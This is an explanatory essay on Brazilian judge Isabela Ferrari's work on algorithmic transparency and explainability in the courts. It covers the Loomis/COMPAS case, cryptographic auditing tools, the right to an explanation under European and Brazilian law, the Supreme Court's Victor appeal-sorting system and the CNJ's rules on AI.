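# Isabela Ferrari on transparency, explainability and human oversight of AI in the courts

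## Isabela Ferrari and the courts the argument is about

Isabela Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge and legal scholar who writes about artificial intelligence in the courts. Ferrari asks what explanation a court owes the people in a case when a machine helps the judge decide it, and who has to check the machine's work. The first papers, from 2018, deal with systems whose results even their developers struggle to explain. The latest text, an essay of December 2025, deals with Brazil's rules for generative AI and defends a rule that lets judges choose whether to mention that they used it. The most interesting question about Ferrari's work is whether this defense is consistent with the earlier demand for explanations.

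Ferrari is a judge who belongs to the Regional Federal Court of the 2nd Region, in Rio de Janeiro. The two texts that matter most here are *Accountability de Algoritmos* and the later *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI*. The author's note to the first lists a master's degree and a doctorate then in progress, both in public law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, and a stay at Harvard Law School as a visiting researcher in 2016/2017. By the time of the second, Ferrari had been a judge for thirteen years, had studied AI in the judiciary since 2016, had written a doctoral thesis on algorithmic discrimination in the courts, and was using AI tools every day. Ferrari's first name is spelled "Isabela" in the Portuguese paper and "Isabella" in the English essay.

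### Why Brazilian courts turned to AI

The 2025 essay opens with three numbers, for which Ferrari cites no source: 80 million pending cases, settlement rates below 8%, and an average of nine decisions per judge per working day. The low settlement rate explains part of the pressure, since a judge usually has to end a case that the parties do not settle.

The backlog figure was right as of the last count before the essay by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which administers and regulates Brazil's courts. The CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025) put the backlog at 80.6 million cases in December 2024. By the start of 2026 it had fallen to 75,011,830, according to the council's figure in Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). The same article gives 79.1 million for 2024, which is 1.5 million below the council's earlier number, presumably because of a revision. On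 either count, the backlog shrank by at least four million cases in a year.

The figure of nine decisions a day also holds up, if it means final judgments. According to the CNJ, Brazilian judges closed 2,389 cases each in 2024, which is between nine and ten a day over some 250 working days. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Brazil* (2026), a country profile of AI in criminal justice, describes the nine as final judgments and estimates all rulings at 100 to 150 a day. Nine judgments in an eight-hour day leave about 53 minutes for each, before subtracting time for hearings and the hundred or so smaller rulings.

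The courts' backlog is currently shrinking. They closed 44.8 million cases in 2024 and received 39.4 million new ones. For 2025, the CNJ's *Monitoramento da Estratégia Nacional do Poder Judiciário* (2026) lists 30.8 million cases decided and 29.9 million distributed, using the narrower count that the council applies to its annual target. Some of the reduction has little to do with faster judging, with or without AI. The Supreme Court and the CNJ changed the rules so that courts could close dormant tax-collection suits over small debts, and the courts closed millions of them.

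The longer trend is worse. New cases rose 61%, from 25.3 million in 2009 to 40.7 million in 2025, while the number of judges rose 18%, according to Campos (2026) in *Data Venia*, a column in the newspaper *Correio Braziliense*. New cases per judge therefore grew by more than a third. In the CNJ's comparison, a Brazilian judge has about 4,300 pending cases and a European judge has 145. Ferrari's premise therefore holds, though the 80 million figure is out of date and the backlog was already falling when the essay appeared. As one would expect with such caseloads, judges' use of AI has risen sharply, as Motta (2026) reported from CNJ data in December 2026 in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*.

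### Programmed algorithms and learners

Ferrari follows the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in defining an algorithm as a sequence of instructions that tells a computer what to do. She divides algorithms into two types, and the later argument about explanation depends on this division.

A programmed algorithm applies a set of instructions to its input, in order, to produce a result. The programmer writes every step and can say afterwards which one produced the result. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's profile gives Poti, a tool at the state court of Rio Grande do Norte, as an example of this plain automation. Poti searches bank accounts for a given sum, updates the amount due in a tax case and transfers the blocked money to an official account. It does not learn, but it can still freeze someone's savings, so machine learning is not the only kind of software that can hurt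 a litigant.

A non-programmed algorithm, which Ferrari calls a learner, reverses the order of work. Developers load the data and the result they want, and the system produces the algorithm that turns one into the other. In Ferrari's example, a bank supplies past credit histories, each labelled good or bad for a loan. During training, the system adjusts its internal variables until its answers match the labels. It can then use the resulting rule, which no person wrote, to judge a new applicant.

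That is supervised learning. In unsupervised learning, the data have no labels and the system looks for groupings itself. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a score, and shifts towards actions that scored well; it is usually trained on games. Artificial neural networks, which Ferrari introduces under supervised learning, pass inputs through layers of connections and give more weight to the connections that led to better results. After enough rounds, the "rule" is a very large set of weights, and reading them one by one explains little.

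Ferrari's account is a lawyer's sketch and is wrong in places. She classifies convolutional networks, the standard tool for recognising images, as unsupervised learning, although engineers mostly train them on labelled pictures. She also says that a learning system changes its own structure while it operates, an error that matters more for courts. Such systems do change during training, but many stop learning once installed and change only when a new version replaces the old one. A court that keeps a copy of the version it used can run the case through it again, so a learning system can be testable even if it is hard to understand.

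Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, became widely known after this paper, but they are also learning systems. Training adjusts them to predict how a text continues.

### Tools that sort, predict and draft

Brazilian courts had 178 AI initiatives in the CNJ's 2024 survey, most of them predictive or analytical, and nearly half the courts reported some use of generative AI, according to a profile by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The "predictive" tools in the profile include some that only group similar cases, which for a litigant is different from forecasting an outcome.

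A sorting tool determines where a case goes. Athos, at the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, groups appeals with similar meanings. Before appeals reach a judge, it flags those that may fit the procedure for repetitive appeals, in which the court settles one legal question for many cases together. Victor, at the Supreme Court, helps officials check whether appeals meet the constitutional requirements for admission. If such a tool errs, an unusual case may be grouped with ordinary ones and decided the same way. Brasil 247 reported that Project Atalaia, which the CNJ launched in June 2026, searches nationwide for artificial or abusive lawsuits. Because a match can imply wrongdoing, a lawyer whose filings match has reason to want to know what the tool looks for.

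A predictive tool estimates something unknown, such as next year's workload or the chance that a defendant will offend again. The second kind of estimate can become part of the decision itself. COMPAS, the American risk-scoring program that appears in Ferrari's early work, produces estimates of this kind. Brazil has mostly avoided such tools, and the CNJ's 2020 rules on AI in the courts, Resolution 332, discouraged predictive models in criminal matters. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice mentions two projects that explore machine learning for sentences from historical data, a second phase of the Sinapse platform in Rondônia and Jerimum/Clara in Rio Grande do Norte, but neither is in use.

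Drafting tools write text for a judge to edit and sign. Assis, at the Rio de Janeiro state court, runs on GPT-4-based models and imitates each judge's style from earlier decisions. Apoia summarises case files, drafts reports and identifies applicable law; Ferrari's regional court developed it before it went onto the judiciary's national platform. The danger is that these tools produce fluent text containing an invented fact or precedent. Drafting tools also overlap with other kinds of tool. Project Sócrates, at the Superior Court of Justice, groups similar appeals so that judges can decide them together, and the stated aim is for it to produce draft decisions from earlier rulings, with a human reviewing them. A mistake in the grouping would then carry over into the reasoning of the draft.

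### What the law already promises a litigant

The duties that follow are older than AI tools and do not mention AI. Because of them, opacity (the difficulty of working out how a system got from its inputs to its output) is a legal problem in a courtroom as well as a technical one.

*Contraditório* is the right of each party to know, answer and influence what may decide the case. Article 5, item LV, of the 1988 Constitution guarantees it together with a full defence, and the 2015 Code of Civil Procedure sets out specific rules for it. Article 9 bars a judge from ruling against a party without first hearing that party, with some exceptions for urgent and similar relief. Article 10 bars a judge from resting a decision on a ground that the parties had no chance to discuss, even one that the judge could raise unprompted. If a risk score influences the judge and the defendant has never seen it,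 the defendant has lost the chance to answer it. Even a defendant who sees the score can say little against it without some idea of what produced it. However, Article 10 concerns grounds of decision, and a judge could reply that a search tool or a first draft is only a way of working. Much of the later dispute about disclosure is over where to draw the line between the two.

Article 93, item IX, of the Constitution requires judges to give reasons and makes a decision without them void. Article 11 of the Code repeats the rule, and Article 489, paragraph 1, lists what does not count as reasoning, including stock phrases that would justify any decision, citing a precedent without showing that the case fits it, and ignoring an argument that could have changed the result. A litigant can therefore challenge the reasons on appeal, and can first ask the same judge to fill a gap in them through a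 motion for clarification. A judge who uses one of the tools above cannot just write that the system found two cases similar, but has to show the similarity. The duty cannot guarantee that the written reasons are the ones that led to the decision. A judge who has already accepted a machine's answer can write a respectable justification for it, or have the machine write one, and the appeal court will see only that justification.

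Article 5, item LIII, establishes the right to a competent judge by providing that only the competent authority may try or sentence anyone. A competent authority is one with jurisdiction under general rules fixed beforehand, and item XXXVII forbids special courts set up for particular cases, so neither the government nor the opposing party can pick who decides a given case. Article 93, item XIV, lets judges delegate routine acts to staff only if those acts decide nothing. A judge who merely signs a program's output has arguably handed the decision to an authority that the law never appointed. This argument stretches a rule about jurisdiction to cover whether the judge examined the case, and it is weaker if the judge read the file and agreed with the output.

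Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Ferrari describes an instance in the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, saying that the judge adopted the COMPAS assessment of high risk and added no analysis.

### Who makes the rules

Brazil's judiciary made its own rules on AI without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. Ferrari explains that the National Council of Justice (CNJ) is an administrative body within the judiciary, headed by the Chief Justice of the Supreme Court, and that its resolutions are administrative acts, which it can amend much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Its power to issue them comes from Article 103-B of the Constitution, which a 2004 amendment added. The article gives the council control over the courts' administration and finances and over judges' professional duties, and lets it issue regulations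 on those matters. The Supreme Court confirmed the reach of this power when it upheld the council's ban on nepotism in the courts, reasoning that the council could base such a rule directly on the Constitution, without a statute.

Under Article 22, only the federal legislature can make procedural law, so the CNJ can tell judges which tools to use and what records to keep, but it cannot relax *contraditório* or the duty to give reasons. The Supreme Court does not answer to the council, according to the CNJ's own statistical summary, although the same person presides over both. Ferrari counts it as an advantage that the CNJ could quickly replace its 2020 rules with Resolution 615 in 2025, but the council can also drop safeguards quickly, without a vote in Congress.

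### The writings

Those marked "open" are free to read online.

- September 2018: *Arbitrium ex machina*, with Daniel Becker and Erik Navarro Wolkart, in the subscription law journal *Revista dos Tribunais*.
- Undated, about late 2018: Ferrari, *Accountability de Algoritmos*. Open.
- By December 2025: doctoral thesis on algorithmic discrimination in the judiciary.
- December 2025: Ferrari, *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI*. Open.

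## Why access to source code does not explain a decision, 2018–2019

Ferrari opens *Accountability de Algoritmos* with three algorithms whose faults surprised people. Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer science student, was programming a robot to play peekaboo when she found its face-recognition software did not detect her face. In New York, software that rated public-school teachers recommended dismissing some whom parents and pupils thought very good. In Wisconsin, a judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a risk score from COMPAS, a program with a secret formula. Ferrari thinks people would have spotted each fault quickly if they could have seen which factors determined the result.

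Buolamwini's story suggests that making source code public, as many lawyers would recommend, is not enough, though Ferrari does not make this point. Buolamwini discovered the fault in the face-recognition software by using it. It recognised her friends but not her, and she finished her project with the help of a white mask. Although anyone could read the code, years later she met the same failure at a start-up in Hong Kong that relied on the same software.

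### The transparency fallacy

Ferrari's argument starts from the opacity of learners, systems that derive their own rules from data. She considers this opacity a bigger worry than poor training data or discriminatory results, a ranking from *Arbitrium ex machina*, her 2018 article with Daniel Becker and Erik Navarro Wolkart.

People often propose opening the source code as the remedy, and companies answer that it is a trade secret. Ferrari says that legal scholars waste time and energy on this quarrel, and she calls the belief behind it the transparency fallacy. She draws on a 2016 survey of the ethics of algorithms by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, which divides transparency into two components. Information is accessible if people can get it, and comprehensible if they can understand it. Publishing a machine-learning system's code provides access, but the code shows only the learning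 method, because the system derived its decision rule from data. Ferrari relies here on *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) by Kroll, Huey and colleagues, and her sentence is close to a translation of theirs.

In an invented example, two courts use identical code to rate defendants. The code tries every possible cut-off for the number of prior convictions and keeps the one that would have misclassified the fewest past defendants. Anyone at or above the cut-off is rated high risk.

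| Illustration | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions of past defendants who did not reoffend | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Prior convictions of past defendants who reoffended | 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Cut-off that the code picks | 2 | 4 |
| Rating of a new defendant with three convictions | High risk | Low risk |

Each cut-off sorts all of its own court's past cases correctly. A lawyer who read every line of the code would not find either cut-off in it, and could not explain why the same defendant is high risk in one court and low risk in the other.

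The lawyer could easily find out, though, by asking for the past cases or the cut-off. The example therefore supports only half of Ferrari's conclusion, and the other half depends on scale. Drawing on the work of Jenna Burrell and others, Ferrari points out that real learning algorithms can combine hundreds or thousands of rules in complicated probabilistic ways. A defendant who received all of these rules would still not understand how they work together. Ferrari does not separate these two reasons, but they call for different remedies, because more disclosure helps when a rule is missing but not when it is too complicated to follow.

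In *Arbitrium ex machina*, Ferrari, Becker and Wolkart count an algorithm as comprehensible only when a person can put the logic of a specific decision into words, for example by explaining how particular inputs influenced it. A general description of the system is not enough. "You have three convictions and this court's cut-off is two" would be, and nobody needs to see any code to understand it, which is why Ferrari calls access to code unnecessary as well as insufficient. The test does not specify who that person must be. An engineer might give an explanation that the defendant, who has to answer the score in court, cannot follow.

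### The Loomis case

Ferrari regards the Loomis case as the most sensitive of the three. In her account, the police arrested Loomis in 2013 after he stole a car, fled from a traffic officer and got involved in a shooting. She says that because COMPAS rated him high risk, he lost his chance of pre-trial release and received a heavier sentence of six years. Several of these details conflict with *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin opinion that upheld the sentence.

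Loomis denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The judge ordered the presentence report, to which the COMPAS assessment was attached, only after the plea, so the assessment cannot have been used to decide whether Loomis waited for trial in jail. The judge cited it when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's criminal history and his record under supervision. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five more of supervision.

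Ferrari's claim that the judge adopted the score without adding any analysis is therefore wrong. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin went to the other extreme and found that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". Yet at sentencing the judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge said later, when Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. Nobody can test such an assurance, and a judge could give it sincerely and still have been swayed by the score.

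Ferrari is also inaccurate about race. She describes the fault in this case as the inadmissible use of ethnicity as a factor that contributed substantially to the risk rating, but Loomis challenged the tool's use of gender. Race came up because the news organisation ProPublica had analysed data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, the developer, disputed this finding. The justices were concerned that the tool's risk factors might correlate with race, but they did not find that race was one of them. The difference matters to an auditor because deleting a race field would not remove a disparity that enters through family background or education.

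The court let judges consider COMPAS scores, within limits. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, may not let it settle whether an offender can live safely under supervision, and has to give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry these warnings:

- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors.
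- Scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the tool rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and it needs constant monitoring as populations change.
- Its developers built it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful but still cannot explain the score. Loomis could not explain it either, because he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, which included 12 earlier arrests, but could not learn how much each one counted. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and had received few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief on the subject.

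The case supports Ferrari's demand for explanations, but it is an awkward example of the transparency fallacy because the immediate obstacle was a trade secret. Access to the formula could have settled the two sides' disagreement over how COMPAS used gender. Loomis contended that gender counted as a risk factor, and the state replied that the program only compared each offender with others of the same sex.

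### Building systems that someone can check

Ferrari looks for remedies outside the law because she finds no legal system with rules that could make a learning algorithm explainable. She adds that nobody has found a full answer outside the law either. Her first recommendation is to design for accountability from the start, since a learning algorithm is hard to control if its developers gave no thought to control.

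She also wants governments to consider which techniques suit which decisions. Some techniques are very opaque, but semantic AI, which represents concepts and their relations explicitly, can justify its choices if developers design it to. Ferrari asks whether a government could legitimately use a black box for a sensitive choice when a semantic system was feasible. She implies that it could not, which goes further than Kroll and colleagues, who treat the choice of an uninterpretable system as a design decision but do not rule out any approach. Choosing an explainable system may sacrifice little where simple tools perform as well as complicated ones. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. A court that wants software to draft text has no such simple substitute.

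Ferrari then borrows four tools from Kroll and colleagues. The tools support "procedural regularity", their term for a decision-maker applying the same announced rules in every case.

Software verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input. Ferrari describes it as examining the program while it runs, which is closer to testing, because a test covers only the cases that somebody tries. Even a proof establishes only that the program matches its specification, and the specification may be unlawful.

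A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. A court could put a file, such as the version of a model it is using, through a function that produces a short code, and publish the code. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and if the court later produces a different file, its code will not match the published one. Ferrari suggests commitments for criteria that have to stay secret for a time, such as the signs that trigger a tax audit. She expects officials to avoid discriminatory criteria if they know the criteria will eventually be disclosed. An official could still refuse to disclose them, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body might then assume the worst about what they contain.

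With a zero-knowledge proof, the holder of a secret can prove a fact about it without revealing it. Ferrari gives the textbook example of two millionaires who want the richer one to pay for dinner but will not disclose their wealth. In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, an agency publishes cryptographic commitments to its rule, the data in a case and the outcome, then proves that applying the rule to the data gives that outcome. The agency could also prove that changing the person's gender would not have changed the score. If Northpointe had built COMPAS to support such proofs, it might have settled the dispute about gender while keeping its formula secret.

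Fair random selection prevents insiders from rerunning a lottery until they get the result they want. Kroll and colleagues apply the idea to the American visa lottery. Brazilian courts could use it when they assign cases to judges by lot.

Ferrari concedes that these tools do not guarantee a fair result. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, makes the same point against Kroll and colleagues, arguing that bias often originates in society and not in the code, so technical constraints cannot guarantee its absence. Ferrari does not acknowledge that the tools also fail her own test. A defendant with proof that the court applied its usual rule still cannot say how three prior convictions affected the rating. The paper's title refers to paths to effective explainability, but the tools mostly provide auditability, which lets an outsider check afterwards how a system behaved.

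Two later papers extend these cryptographic tools, but neither would give a litigant the reasons for a decision. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) covers the whole process of building and running a model. A provider can, for example, commit to its training data without publishing them. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) addresses fairness, which procedural regularity leaves out, and computing overhead. In its method, OATH, the provider adds a few signatures and a commitment to each answer, which it still returns at close to normal speed. An auditor then relies on probabilistic checks instead of a full proof for every answer.

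### What access gives an expert

Kroll and colleagues, on whom Ferrari relies most, are less dismissive of access to source code than she is. They accept that full or partial transparency helps in many cases. They rank black-box testing, in which an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, as the least powerful way to examine a system, because an auditor who can read the code searches for faults more effectively. They mention a study of online advertising which showed that changing a user's gender affected the adverts for high-paying jobs, but the researchers, working from outside the system, could not identify the mechanism.

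Access to the data helps even more. In the two-court example, an auditor with the past cases could rerun the code, obtain the cut-off and see what happens to a defendant with one fewer conviction. Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, complained that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California, a question Northpointe could have answered with a single document.

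Kroll and colleagues give good reasons to limit access: people can game published criteria, the data may be private, and a system that updates itself after every decision will have changed before anyone finishes studying it. In a court, lawyers could draft around a known filter, and case files contain many private facts. But a court can meet both concerns by giving an auditor confidential access, and it can deal with the updates by storing the version it used.

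A narrower version of Ferrari's argument holds. Published code alone does not give a litigant an explanation, and most litigants could not understand a large machine-learning model even with full access to it. But she is wrong to treat the dispute over trade secrets as a distraction, because someone has to check whether an explanation is true, and an expert can do that better with access to the system.

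### The right to an explanation in Europe and Brazil

Ferrari and Becker (2018), in *O direito à explicação sobre decisões automatizadas*, compared EU and Brazilian law on the transparency of automated decisions, the right to a review and the right to an explanation. They called the right to an explanation contested, and it still is. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people who face certain fully automated decisions can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. The GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in a recital, which guides interpretation but is not legally binding.

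Franzolin, Monteiro and De Laurentis (2025) conclude in *A (In) Existência de Um Direito à Explicação de Decisões Automatizadas* that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of automated decisions. In February 2025, however, the EU's Court of Justice held in Case C-203/22 that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a company does not satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula. The second holding is very close to Ferrari's point about the transparency fallacy. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds an express right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

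Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, is vaguer. Under Article 20, people can request a review of fully automated decisions that affect their interests, and whoever controls the data must provide clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets. The law originally required a human to carry out the review. Law 13,853 of 2019 removed that requirement, so an organisation can use one algorithm to review another's decision. Cardoso (2020), in *Decisões automatizadas e a (in)efetiva tutela dos direitos e garantias fundamentais*, argues that the change can undermine explanation as well as review. That seems right, since a human reviewer would have to understand a decision before defending it.

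A bigger obstacle for litigants is that the right covers only fully automated decisions. A judge signs the ruling, and on a strict reading the article excludes any decision that involves a human. Franzolin and colleagues describe a looser reading of the equivalent GDPR rule, which would cover decisions without meaningful human involvement, but a litigant would then have to prove that the judge merely signed. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 avoids this problem by extending the right to recommendations and predictions, so a defendant in Loomis's position could use it. The explanation would have to state how much the system contributed.

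Franzolin and colleagues doubt that explanation techniques can make a complex system fully understandable to everyone, even when they reduce the algorithm to its simplest form. They would rather tell people which factors influenced the decision and whether the system followed its decision rules. Someone who learns that the system did not follow them could ask for a human to intervene. The list of factors would meet the test in *Arbitrium ex machina*, and checking whether the system followed its rules is again a check of procedural regularity.

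Methods for producing such a list already existed when Ferrari wrote. Her references include a 2016 paper by Anupam Datta and colleagues on measuring the influence of each input, though she does not discuss it. Roughly, their method replaces one input with random values and measures how much the results change. A defendant might learn that prior arrests moved the score a lot and age only slightly, and a lawyer could challenge that. But someone has to be able to run the system to produce or check the answer.

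## Applying the argument to Brazilian courts, 2020–2024

By 2020 Ferrari was writing about Victor, the Brazilian Supreme Court's software for sorting appeals. In the Loomis case, a company had kept its formula secret. A public court owns Victor, so trade secrecy is much less of an obstacle to transparency.

In 2023, 62 of Brazil's 91 courts reported a total of 140 AI projects, according to the Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025). More than half of the projects were still planned or in early development, but the number of systems in use had more than tripled since 2020.

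### How Victor sorts appeals

A litigant who thinks a lower court has violated the Constitution can bring an extraordinary appeal to the Supreme Court. Under a 2004 constitutional amendment, the litigant must show that the appeal raises a question of "general repercussion", meaning one that matters economically, politically, socially or legally beyond the case itself. The court gives each question a numbered theme, which largely determines what happens to the appeals that raise it. If the court has found that a theme lacks general repercussion, appeals under that theme fail. If it has ruled on the merits, the lower courts apply the ruling to the other appeals, and if it has not ruled yet, those appeals usually wait.

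The court started Victor with the University of Brasília in late 2017. According to Coelho's master's dissertation, *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (2025), Victor now converts scanned pages into text, finds where each document in the file begins and ends, and labels the types of document that the court uses most. It then suggests a theme if the appeal seems to fit a common one. Victor is a learner in Ferrari's sense, so no programmer wrote down which words put an appeal under which theme.

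### From 40 minutes to a few seconds

The Standing International Forum of Commercial Courts, a network of judges, offers *Victor* (Ferrari and Becker, 2020), a short piece on the system. According to the forum's introduction, the Supreme Court is using AI to cut the initial analysis of a case from 40 minutes to a few seconds.

This figure compares a person's working time with a computer's and leaves out the time staff spend checking the result. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes, and an analyst who rejects a suggestion then needs the full 40 minutes to classify the appeal. If one suggestion in ten is wrong, the average is 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 14 minutes per appeal. The ten-minute check is invented, but the error rate is close to what the court reports for its most common themes.

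Fourteen minutes would still save the court about two-thirds of the work. But an analyst could cut the time to a few seconds only by accepting Victor's suggestions without reading the appeals. After nine correct suggestions in a row, an analyst may well be tempted to do that, which is how automation bias develops.

### Ferrari's chapters, book and thesis

Becker and Ferrari also wrote two book chapters on Victor, one in Portuguese and one in English. Copyright restricts both texts, and the public catalogue gives only their section headings. The Portuguese chapter, *Um olhar sobre Victor, a inteligência artificial do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, has sections on strengths and on "points of attention", and a conclusion on whether we can trust Victor. The English chapter, *Victor, the Brazilian Supreme Court's artificial intelligence*, has sections headed "Beauty?" and "Beast?". The headings don't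 show which strengths and concerns Becker and Ferrari had in mind, or whether they decided to trust Victor.

The contents of *Justiça Digital*, a book Ferrari coordinated, show her move from algorithms in general to particular courts. She wrote three consecutive chapters on algorithms that make decisions, covering in turn how non-programmed algorithms work, their risks and regulation. All three were in the first edition, published in 2019, before Brazil's courts had national rules on AI. The second edition, from 2021, added chapters on specific projects, including Mandamus (an AI system for carrying out court orders) and Victor. Becker wrote the Victor chapter with Francisco de Mesquita Laux and Natasha Amaral Rojtenberg, so its views are not necessarily Ferrari's.

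Ferrari's doctoral thesis is titled *Algorithmic Discrimination within the Judiciary* in English, according to RegHorizon's biography *Isabela Ferrari*. In 2018 she ranked opacity as a bigger worry than discriminatory results, but the title alone does not establish that she changed her mind, or what limits the thesis would place on decision systems in courts.

Ferrari also spoke on the subject to audiences abroad. According to RegHorizon, she gave the Trinidad and Tobago judiciary's Distinguished Jurist Lecture in 2021 and taught on UNESCO's online course on AI and the rule of law. In November 2022 she discussed AI, law and social justice with Kobi Leins on a podcast listed in her profile at the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute.

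### What the Supreme Court disclosed about Victor

Coelho tested how open the court was by emailing it eleven questions on 5 May 2025. He wrote twice more. On 30 May the court told him to use its ombudsman's website, and on 11 June it sent answers from its technology department, mostly a sentence or two per question.

The court said that Victor suggests a theme as soon as a petition enters its digital system, and that an analyst then checks whether the appeal fits the theme. Accuracy varies by theme and is around 90% for the themes that currently bring in the most appeals. Legal specialists assess accuracy, and the staff who use the tool help identify performance problems. The court keeps Victor's inferences, and an auditor could see the code if the court's senior administration ordered it.

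When asked, the court said it gives the public no explanation of how Victor works and no report on its performance, because Victor only suggests themes and never assigns one without supervision. Coelho finds this inadequate because the supervisors can also make mistakes, and nobody outside the court knows how often they do. He also points out that the court did not invoke the public interest to justify not disclosing Victor's errors.

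Coelho's criticism is fair, though his evidence is a single set of brief answers from the institution that runs the system. He warns that the answers reflect the views of particular officials at a particular time. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret because it describes Victor's suggestions before anyone corrects them. The share of appeals that end up under the wrong theme could be far lower than 10%. If Victor got 100 appeals out of 1,000 wrong, five appellants would be affected if analysts caught 95 of the errors, and 50 if they caught only half. The court could estimate the real number by having other lawyers classify a sample of past appeals without seeing Victor's suggestions.

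Victor also stops suggesting themes that rarely come up. Coelho fears that appeals on those themes might miss the general-repercussion check. The court's answer does not support this, since staff can still classify those appeals by hand, as they did before Victor. A more likely risk is that an analyst who sees no suggestion will assume that no theme applies.

### An appeal under the wrong theme

Suppose a patient sues a state government for an expensive drug that Anvisa, Brazil's drug regulator, has registered but the public health system does not supply. The patient loses and appeals to the Supreme Court. The appeal belongs under Theme 6, which covers costly drugs that the system does not supply. She could still win under that theme by proving, among other things, that the drug works, that the system offers no substitute and that she cannot afford it.

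But much of the petition is about Anvisa, and Victor suggests Theme 500, under which courts generally cannot order the state to provide drugs that Anvisa has not registered. A clerk accepts the suggestion, and the Supreme Court sends the case back for the state court to apply Theme 500. The patient is now likely to lose on the ground that her drug is unregistered, even though Anvisa has registered it.

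To contest the error, she needs to know which theme the court applied, what question that theme covers and which facts supposedly put her case under it. She can then produce the drug's registration. The duty to give reasons supports her, because a judge who cites a precedent has to show that the case fits it. *Contraditório* supports her too, since she must have a chance to argue that the theme does not apply. *Supreme robot*, an article on Victor, also treats the reasons for decisions as a way to hold the Supreme Court accountable.

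In practice she may find it hard to get a hearing. The Supreme Court has generally refused to hear appeals against an order that merely returns a case under a theme, because it considers that such an order decides nothing. She would have to raise the mistake in the state court. So the order and Victor's suggestion both count as preliminary steps, although together they have changed which rule applies to her.

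None of this requires her to know how Victor works. Anyone with the file can check whether Anvisa has registered the drug, so a person can fully explain the correct theme in legal terms without understanding the software. By contrast, nothing in the file shows what a risk score like Loomis's should have been. Ferrari's demand for an explanation of how inputs influenced a result therefore matters more for predictive tools than for sorting tools, at least when one litigant wants to correct a single error.

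Information about Victor matters more when the same error affects many people. If Victor regularly confuses these two themes, each patient sees only her own case. Coelho worries that the court could admit one appeal and reject another that raises the same constitutional question. He goes too far in saying that only the people affected can point out errors that both the system and its reviewers miss, because an auditor with the stored inferences could count how often Victor confused the themes and how often staff corrected it. But the patients know their own cases best and have the strongest motive to complain. A note in each case file, giving the theme that Victor suggested and the name of the person who confirmed it, would help them and take little work to add.

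### Resolution 332 and Ferrari's proposals

The CNJ issued Resolution 332 in August 2020 and replaced it with Resolution 615 in 2025. The table compares the main requirements of Resolution 332 with Ferrari's early proposals and with what the Supreme Court told Coelho.

| | Resolution 332 | Ferrari's early papers | Victor in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Courts must publicise a system's techniques, performance and risk of error | Publishing code is neither necessary nor sufficient | No public explanation or performance report |
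| Explanation | A satisfactory explanation of any decision that a system proposes, which a human authority can audit | A person can say how particular inputs influenced the decision | The court keeps the inferences but does not publish them |
| Discrimination | Courts must test for bias before use and abandon a system if they cannot remove it | Cryptographic tools let outsiders check that a court applied its announced criteria | Coelho did not ask |
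| Human review | Users can revise both the proposal and the data behind it, and are not bound by it | A judge should analyse a score before adopting it | An analyst checks each suggestion |

The two sets of proposals are most alike on the choice of technique. Under Article 19, courts choosing a technique for systems that help prepare judicial decisions had to give the most weight to whether it could explain the steps that led to its result. This is less strict than Ferrari's implied rule against black boxes where an explainable system is feasible, because a court could still choose an opaque system if it had strong enough reasons.

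The CNJ may have taken the idea from the Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems rather than from Ferrari. The resolution's preamble cites the charter, which also calls for transparency, non-discrimination and control by the user.

The four tools that Ferrari borrowed from Kroll and colleagues cannot guarantee that a rule is fair. The resolution demanded more, because Article 7 required courts to check a system for discriminatory tendencies before putting it into use. For Victor, a sensible test would compare error rates for appeals by public defenders, who represent people too poor to pay a lawyer, with those for appeals by private law firms. Victor converts scanned pages into text, so it might do worse on low-quality scans, and one group might file more of them.

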